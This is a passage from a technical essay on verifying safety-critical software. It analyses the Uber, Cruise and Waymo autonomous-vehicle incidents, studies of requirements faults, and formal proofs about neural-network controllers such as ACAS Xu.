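This was above the software's limit but below the 9 m/s² that police estimated the car could achieve on that road. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked at full strength, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph.

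The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber's design depended on a person responding in time, as Boeing had assumed 737 MAX pilots would. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, a kind of runtime guard, partly because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors.

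The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB describes the discarded path history, the missing goal for pedestrians and the braking delay as parts of the design. One can fairly safely infer that the chip and the code would have passed a check against their specifications. Testing the perception software on people pushing bicycles at night might have revealed the unstable labels, but the NTSB considered mistakes of this kind normal in a system under development.

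Checking perception and prediction together would have been more useful. If engineers had tried to prove that the software always predicts that an object moving steadily towards the car's lane will enter it, whatever its label, the proof would have failed as soon as they considered a change of label. They had reason to check this. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalking pedestrians during tests, and Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

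Investigators with access to the car's logs uncovered these design choices only after the crash. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for the possibility of jaywalking, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

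### Cruise in San Francisco

Much of the public evidence about the Cruise crash comes from the company itself. Cruise (2024) filed two reports with a California regulator, one by a law firm and the other a redacted technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise had hired. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report covers none of GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reads the same material more critically, from a safety engineer's perspective.

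On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

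The software's response to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and where. The car would make an emergency stop after a severe collision and might pull over to the outermost lane after a less severe one. To allow for wrong labels, Cruise's engineers had the software treat anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. Exponent therefore concluded that the changes in the pedestrian's label did not affect what the car did after hitting her.

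The engineers had not made the same allowance for wrong positions. The software worked out the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact, when the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, which contributed to the decision.

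The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. Cruise's software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

#### Would verification have found the fault?

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the system can work as built and still be inadequate for the situation. Checking the chip, or checking the collision code against its rules, would probably have revealed no fault.

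Checking the map against the street might have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian in this case, because the software would then have treated the car's location as an acceptable place to stop. But if the car had misjudged the same impact in an inner lane, it would still have pulled over. Better perception software might also have helped, since the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly.

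Koopman argues that a car which has probably just hit a pedestrian should not move again without at least a remote operator's approval. Engineers could specify this rule and verify that the planning software follows it, and the car would not need to know exactly where the person is. The rule would sometimes leave cars blocking traffic, and San Francisco officials were already unhappy with Cruise for obstructing roads and emergency crews, which is why a designer might have wanted the car to pull over. I think blocking traffic would be justified after a collision with a person.

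Again, the crash revealed the fault. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Early the next morning, Cruise's engineers worked out what had happened from the car's data. The company later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash, according to a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

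#### Could the car have avoided her?

The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the car had to begin braking by then to avoid touching her, but it sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman correctly concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time, but its software would have had to react the instant she landed or act on earlier signs of danger.

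The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. Even before that, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. However, the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

Exponent suggests in its summary that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment the car could have braked in time. Exponent's claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her is more plausible, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

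Koopman also describes an earlier moment, when the pedestrian was walking through the Cruise car's lane. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, so the prediction would pass a test of accuracy, but that test would not show whether the car drove cautiously enough. Koopman thinks the car may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down or take other action to protect a pedestrian they are approaching in a crosswalk.

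### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers generally have to wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path. The features had not caused this before the update. Waymo does not specify in the report whether the new prediction method was a learned model, though this seems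 likely.

Verification probably had a better chance of finding this fault in advance than the faults in the other cases. Engineers could turn much of the relevant traffic law into a rule for the planning software: if the car perceives a school bus with active signals, it must not proceed, whatever the prediction software reports about other vehicles. Trying to prove that the software obeys this rule would have exposed the conflict with the features for priority vehicles. A check of the chip would have found nothing, and more accurate predictions would not have fixed the order of priorities. Testing the complete system with stopped school buses after the update might also have revealed the problem. These are inferences from Waymo's description of the fault, which does not cover the tests the company ran before release.

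People found the fault on public roads. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, a media report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date prompted the regulator to open an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while studying a rise in such incidents. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions.

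According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus passing violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates. Some of those five could have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but that cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB examined in a new investigation.

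NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, in preliminary findings, that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Verifying that the car stays stopped when told the signals are active would not have prevented this, because the assistant's answer was false. Checking the chip or the code would not have corrected that answer. Engineers would need to find out how reliably remote assistants answer such questions with the video and time they have in practice.

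The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these findings in March 2026, and the later incidents may not all have happened for the same reason. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

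Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo maintains its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. That could be true despite these incidents. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus on 12 January. But comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires data on how often each encounters school buses, and a low overall violation rate would not excuse a known fault that engineers could fix.

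Waymo has since recalled its software over other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Engineers can look for a wrong priority by analysing the planning software, but they have to test the car on construction zones to learn how often it fails to recognise them.

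## How often is the specification at fault rather than the parts?

Researchers in software safety often say that most accidents involving software come from its requirements rather than from programming mistakes. Nancy Leveson, who studies such accidents, wrote this in 1986. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, later attributed over 90% of failures to requirements, citing an unnamed study from JPL that "has become folklore". Johnson and Holloway quote both statements in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software* and argue that such claims can mislead.

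If the claim is true, checking a part against its specification misses the main source of accidents. But the studies usually cited for it are small and count different things, and none of the figures below is close to 90%. The "software requirements" in these studies are mostly specifications in Jackson and Zave's sense.

### Accidents and incidents

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents from 1996 to 1999, including Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file in its ground software used English units instead of metric. A Titan rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant. Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, for four months after a series of errors in changing its software and operating the spacecraft.

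Leveson found similar conditions behind each of these faults, including complacency, unclear responsibilities, poor or missing specifications, and unrealistic tests. On the day of the Titan launch, for example, the software was reporting a roll rate of zero when it should have been sensing the Earth's rotation, and nobody was responsible for checking.

Leveson concludes that in most cases the components "operated according to their specifications" and that the harm came from their combined behaviour. This describes Ariane 5 better than the Titan launch, where someone entered a wrong number. The qualitative study gives no percentages, and five accidents chosen because they involved software couldn't yield a reliable one. It also doesn't compare them with successful missions, so it is hard to tell how much the conditions they shared contributed.

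The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, did publish numbers. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers failures of control systems, and its analysis of incidents is unchanged from the 1995 edition. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
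| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest category, accounting for 15 of the 34 incidents. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. They probably weren't random, since HSE used its case studies to show that obvious defects could have been prevented.

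### Errors found before and after launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers caught during integration and system testing of two spacecraft. Voyager had 87 safety-related errors and Galileo had 122. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the human error likely.

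The same error can count as bad code or as a bad requirement, depending on how far back the analyst traces its cause. In about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software did not meet its functional requirements. Lutz found that developers made these mistakes mainly because they had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

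A later study found less trouble with requirements once spacecraft were in flight. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft. Engineers responded to 44 of them by changing the flight software. They changed only the code in 15 cases, changed the design logic in nine, and added new requirements in 11. Most of the rest were unclassified.

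Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events, such as a message queue that overflowed after two redundant units both failed. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, including a damaged solar panel. Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. They had usually been incomplete, and the missing cases were hard to foresee. Lutz and Mikulski also warn that engineers sometimes fix something other than the part that failed. Engineers can't replace a solar panel on the way to Mars, so they add a software requirement instead.

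### The record of airliner software

The strongest evidence that verification works comes from passenger aircraft. The 1992 guidelines DO-178B describe how to show that an aircraft's software correctly implements the system requirements allocated to it. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 66 objectives for documents, reviews and tests. One of these requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly they exercise the code's branches. This forces the requirements to be very detailed and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

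Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. Daniels also found that in most of the incidents on Ladkin's list of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft, the software had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation, as at Warsaw. Very few seemed to involve software that failed to meet its requirements. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, attributes essentially all flight-software failures to improper requirements and none to programming errors, but relies on incident reports and anecdotal evidence because the companies do not publish their internal data.

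A very high share of faults in the specification can be a sign of good verification. Suppose a project would have 100 dangerous faults without verification, 40 in the specification and 60 in the code. If verification removes all 60 coding faults, the specification's share rises from 40% to 100%, although there are still only 40 specification faults.

It is less clear how much credit DO-178B deserves. Daniels found no public data on the defect rates it achieves, and cites an analysis that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between software certified to the highest level and software certified to the next level down. Rushby suggests that experienced companies, slow changes in aircraft design, close oversight by manufacturers and massive whole-system testing may all have helped. Regulators' guidance associates "extremely improbable" catastrophic failures with a rate of about one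 in a billion flight hours. Rushby doubts that the software is this reliable and, counting incidents as well as accidents, suggests a failure rate of around one in ten million hours, or worse.

Daniels and Rushby wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, which fit the pattern they describe because MCAS did what its designers had specified. If the crashes count as software accidents, though, it is no longer true that software has never brought down an airliner.

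### Hindsight and categories

After almost any accident, somebody can write a requirement that would have prevented it. Johnson and Holloway argue that this leads investigators to conclude, fallaciously, that there must have been a failure to capture the requirements, because engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it. By this reasoning, nearly every accident counts as evidence that requirements are to blame. It is much harder to show that better requirements work would have found the problem in advance.

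Johnson and Holloway also compare two large counts of bug reports. Vinter classified more than 1,000 reports from seven projects on embedded real-time systems and attributed 24% to requirements. Beizer had earlier classified more than 16,000 reports from major software projects funded by the US government and attributed only 8% to requirements. They doubt that the government projects were so much better at requirements, and attribute the difference to the number of categories, since Vinter used nine and Beizer used several dozen.

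This explanation is plausible, although they do not test it by sorting one set of reports both ways. Vinter's own breakdown supports it to some extent. Misunderstandings made up 48% of the requirements problems, and another analyst might have put many of these under design. Missing constraints made up 19%, which is less than 5% of all the bug reports. (Johnson and Holloway have trouble with figures too. They say that HSE attributed 40% of incidents to requirements and 26% to hardware failures, which does not match HSE's breakdown.)

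A newer count has the same difficulty. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that adding code could have averted 22 of them (40%), and that 10 (18%) were traditional programming errors. The 40% includes missing requirements, but Prokop acknowledges that the figure depends on hindsight. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop questions whether a requirement should have covered the date line, or whether realistic testing would have been a better way to find the problem.

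Some of the classifications are debatable. Prokop counts Ariane 5 as a programming error, but Le Lann argued that the programmers had done nothing wrong. Prokop also lists the 737 MAX among the "unknown-unknowns", which a project could not reasonably have discovered in advance. That is hard to accept, given Boeing's 2012 simulator session.

| Study | What it counted | Share attributed to specification or requirements |
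| --- | --- | --- |
| HSE, as reported by FMLink | 34 control-system incidents | 44% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | 40%, as "absence of code" |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 44 changes to flight software after critical anomalies | 25%, as new requirements |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports | 24% |
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports | 8% |

The shares are higher for incidents than for bug reports. Perhaps testing removes most programming mistakes before a system enters service, so specification mistakes make up more of what remains. But hindsight is also strongest after something has gone badly wrong, which may make people quicker to blame the specification. The two explanations cannot be separated using these figures.

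### The engine controller with cracked solder

Johnson and Holloway illustrate their objection with a Boeing 717 that took off from Launceston, Australia, on 4 October 2002. About three minutes after the crew applied full power, fuel flow to the right engine dropped to zero. The engine's electronic controller had detected faults in both redundant channels and cut power to the fuel valve, which a spring then closed. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

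Engineers had filled the unused memory in channel A with binary 1s, some of which flipped to 0s. The channel then failed its checksum, a test for altered data. One could call this a requirements error, because the designers had made a wrong assumption about how the memory would behave. One could also call it a design error, or a failure to check the design against an earlier requirement to tolerate flipped bits.

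Channel B had cracked solder joints at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they warmed and cooled. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so both were vulnerable to the same stress. The controller also did not always issue a maintenance warning when a fault came and went.

Twenty days later, the same aircraft's left engine lost power, even though the aviation authority had told the operator to review the fault codes every day. Six days after that, an American crew reported a similar failure. Each time, inspectors found cracked joints in both channels, which a better choice of memory pattern would not have repaired.

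The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, modified the resistor mountings and improved the warnings. None of the recommendations dealt directly with how engineers develop requirements. An investigator who blamed only the requirements might have changed the memory pattern and left the solder joints as they were.

One could still describe the cracked solder as a specification problem. The design relied on the domain assumption that the two channels would fail independently, and the shared resistor type undermined it. That is useful for the next designer to know. But if cracked solder counts as a specification error, it is hard to think of a hardware failure that would not.

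### Can these figures be applied to learned controllers?

There may be no comparable count for learned controllers. The driving cases described earlier are too few to provide one, and the older categories fit learned components badly. A network that fails to recognise a construction zone may have no faulty line of code and may not have violated any written condition on pixels. One analyst might blame the specification, another the training data and a third the network itself.

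The airliner record is even harder to apply to learned controllers. DO-178B's tests depend on requirements detailed enough to match the branches in the code, and nobody can write such requirements for a network's weights. In *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, a talk on aircraft computer systems, Rushby warns that it is not productive to treat a learning system as merely another way to implement software and then try to apply DO-178B to it.

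A model of certification helps to explain why. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability p that a program contains no faults that could cause a serious failure. If it does contain such faults, let q be its chance of failing on each flight. The probability that it gets through n flights without failing is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

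Suppose q is one in a million and the fleet makes a million flights. If assurance justifies a p of 0.99, the chance of no failure is about 99.4%, and it never falls below 99% however many flights follow. If p is zero, the chance is about 37% and keeps falling with more flights. Engineers expect a trained perception model to make some mistakes, so they can rarely justify a high p for it. They have to find out how often it fails and whether the rest of the system can tolerate those failures.

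Learned controllers could therefore have more specification faults than airliner software but a smaller share of accidents caused by them, because the networks themselves would also fail more often. The existing figures are good evidence that specification faults are common enough to matter, but they don't measure how much risk a proof removes. A company that proves its network meets a specification cannot cite HSE's 44% figure for specification faults and claim to have eliminated the other 56% of accidents. A useful count would need categories fixed in advance, analysts who classify each incident independently, and a record of how much the systems had been used.

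## What does a proof about a neural-network controller show?

A proof about a neural-network controller can show that the network meets its specification, which is claim 3 in the chain. If the proof also uses equations for the plant, it can cover part of claim 4, for example that one aircraft stays clear of another. Researchers can produce both kinds of proof for small networks, often within minutes, but proofs that include the plant are harder and need more assumptions.

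### Bounding a network's output

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to the results. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a trained network follows a precise sequence of instructions, so engineers can apply the same kind of mathematical analysis to it as to a program. Even when a full task, such as recognising pedestrians, is too hard to specify, they can state that a small change to an image should not change its label, or that a controller's output should stay within certain limits.

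Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, that both lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Testing a million pairs of inputs would not prove this, because infinitely many others would remain untested. Bound propagation instead passes whole ranges through the network. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1, as does ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the claim.

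The bound is loose because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which would require a to be both greater and less than b. This happens because the calculation treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable, which Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*.

Branching on whether a ≥ b solves the problem here. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

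Verifiers can often avoid such splits by keeping track of formulas as well as numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that encloses each function between two linear expressions. When z is between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

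Here a and b cancel, so the proof needs no branching, but proofs of other claims do. For example, ReLU(a − b) never exceeds a, but the linear bound shows only that it exceeds a by at most 0.5. In such cases, alpha-beta-CROWN splits the input range into smaller pieces and calculates new bounds for each, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

Branching can require a great deal of computation. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these without examining them individually, but a verifier may still run out of time or finish with a bound that is too loose. The result is then "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is faulty. A counterexample is much more informative, because an engineer can run the network on it and look at the output.

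### Adding the plant

A closed-loop proof has to follow the network's outputs through the plant and back to the network's next inputs. Forward reachability does this with sets of states, beginning with all possible initial states. At each step, the verifier bounds the network's outputs over the current set, uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state, and checks whether this set overlaps with the unsafe states. If there is no overlap before the end of the time horizon, the system is safe until then. An overlap is inconclusive, because the calculated set is usually larger than the set of states the system can actually reach.

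Suppose a controller has to keep a number x close to zero. At each step it outputs u = −x/2, and the plant adds u to x, so x halves. x starts between −1 and 1, and the unsafe states are those where x is at least 2 or at most −2. If the verifier treats x and u as independent, it calculates that x lies between −1.5 and 1.5 after one step, and between −2.25 and 2.25 after two. The calculated range now overlaps the unsafe states, although the real system only gets closer to zero.

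CLIPPER, the verifier introduced in *Closing the Loop*, can preserve these dependencies from one step to the next, and it splits a set when the bounds are too loose. This delays the problem, but Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert*, a study of automated drug dosing, that the errors still compound over successive steps, so such verifiers cannot give guarantees over unlimited time.

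A barrier certificate avoids following the system step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. Write X₀ for the set of starting states, U for the set of unsafe states, and g(x) for the state that comes after x when the controller is running. The function must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in U
3. B(g(x)) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0

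The system starts where B is zero or negative, and the third condition keeps it there at every later step, so it can never enter U. If the system moves continuously, with ẋ = f(x, π(x)) describing its motion under the controller π, engineers can replace the third condition with

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

B therefore decreases whenever the system is on the boundary of the region where B ≤ 0, so the system cannot leave that region.

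In the halving example, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 for every starting state and at least 3 for every unsafe one. If x² ≤ 1, then the next value of B is x²/4 − 1, which is at most −0.75. This proves that the system is safe forever, whereas the crude reachability calculation failed after two steps.

Finding B is the hard part. Engineers can train a second neural network as the certificate and use a verifier to check the conditions. Li and colleagues note that many such problems in control reduce to checking an inequality over a range of states, which is the kind of problem alpha-beta-CROWN handles.

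The methods make different assumptions:

| Proof | Dynamics | Sensing | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | None | None, but the proof covers only inputs in the stated range | One run |
| Forward reachability | Equations of motion, with limits on any disturbance | The controller receives the true state, unless the proof allows for a bounded error | A fixed horizon, usually short |
| Barrier certificate | The same, and the equations must stay true for as long as the guarantee is to last | The same | Unlimited |

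*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) shows what is needed to relax the assumption about sensing. In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering commands. The researchers measured the network's errors on a test set of simulated images, then calculated whether the aircraft could leave the runway with the worst possible errors within a given limit.

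They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if its errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of those in the test set. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7%, the steering formula was no longer safe with the same settings, but they found other settings that were. The proof depends on these measured errors and contains no condition on the images themselves, so it doesn't rule out larger errors on a real runway, which rain or worn paint could produce. But the calculation is pessimistic, since real errors are unlikely to take the worst possible values at every moment for 20 seconds. An occasional error outside the limits would probably not send the aircraft off the runway.

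### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Research on verifying neural networks has relied heavily on one example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace TCAS II, the system on today's airliners. ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

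Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the system's designers had calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations and stored the results in a table. The table holds 600 million numbers, which may be too many for the certified computers on unmanned aircraft, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory and on how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles that describe its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and the 45 networks have about 600,000 weights in total, a thousandth as many numbers as the table.

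One well-known open-loop property of these networks is that they output a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But the requirement is that the aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The turn may be in the wrong direction or come too late, or a later advisory may reverse it. Whether any of these leads to a near mid-air collision depends on how the aircraft move.

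Manzanas Lopez and colleagues examined the closed-loop question for ten encounters, which involved five of the 45 networks and had both aircraft flying at the same altitude. Each encounter covered a range of starting positions, for example 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Two verifiers proved that the aircraft remained safely separated in all ten. The researchers said they did not intend these encounters to cover every situation.

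### What Bak and Tran found

Two members of that team, Bak and Tran, then attempted a proof for the whole operating range in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that flew at constant speed and followed each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The real system would have to cope with pilot delay, sensor noise and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

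The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They divided all near-collision states into about 1.27 million small groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If they could trace a collision back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 km, the limit of the system's range), they had found an encounter the system should have handled but did not.

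They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps before passing them to the networks, so that the number of cases was finite. They called the result the quantized system. Because the method only runs the networks, it also avoids the rounding problems that can make other verifiers declare a false claim proved. When they found a near-collision in the quantized system, they could replay the encounter with the original networks to check whether it was real.

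The search usually found near-collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the system switched suddenly from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the failure.

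The first of these encounters shows why the open-loop property was not enough. The network responded to the danger with a turn, but the aircraft still came too close to each other. Bak and Tran suggest increasing the system's range or adding an advisory not to turn.

#### The range they could prove safe

Many of the near-collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's own speed. They proved that the quantized system was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flew at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found that the original networks allowed a near-collision at 964.1 feet per second.

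Two restrictions limit how useful this result is. The proved range starts at about 680 mph, faster than airliners normally cruise, while the networks are meant to work from about 68 mph (100 feet per second) upwards. The proof also applies only to the quantized system, so an aircraft would need to carry the version that rounds its inputs, which might perform slightly worse. Bak and Tran present this version as a possible route to certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table that engineers can check entry by entry.

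The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so it could miss a near-collision that begins and ends between two checks. If two aircraft fly directly at each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, they close at 2,400 feet per second and pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. Checking only once a second does not affect their counterexamples, which are near-collisions at the moment of a check.

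#### Would simulation have found the failures?

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same favourable assumptions, sampling evenly across the operating range.

| Type of encounter | Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | Highest own speed in an unsafe simulation | Highest own speed in a near-collision found by working backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same altitude | 17.07 | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
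| Changing relative altitude | 0.07 | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation was enough to show that the system was unsafe when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but it would probably have missed the other failures. With an average of 0.07 unsafe runs per batch, a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing none. Even 150 million simulations of each type found no near-collisions at speeds close to the highest ones Bak and Tran found by working backwards.

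Lin and colleagues found something similar with a simulated rover that had to avoid obstacles despite errors in its estimated position. They ran 10,000 random simulations from each starting point on a grid, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe starting points that their calculation identified. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the calculation searched for a sequence of errors that would steer the rover into an obstacle.

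#### How much do the near-collisions matter?

The near-collisions are a poor guide to how dangerous the prototype would be in practice. Bak and Tran gave every speed in the operating range equal weight, but aircraft do not fly at all those speeds equally often. Earlier researchers had simulated 1.5 million encounters based on how aircraft really manoeuvre and compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, and no system could prevent every collision with a faster aircraft that was trying to cause one.

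The intruders in Bak and Tran's study flew straight and were not trying to hit anything. In at least one case, there would have been no danger if the system had done nothing. An operator would want to know about the collisions a system causes as well as those it prevents, but a comparison of totals can hide the ones it causes because it prevents more.

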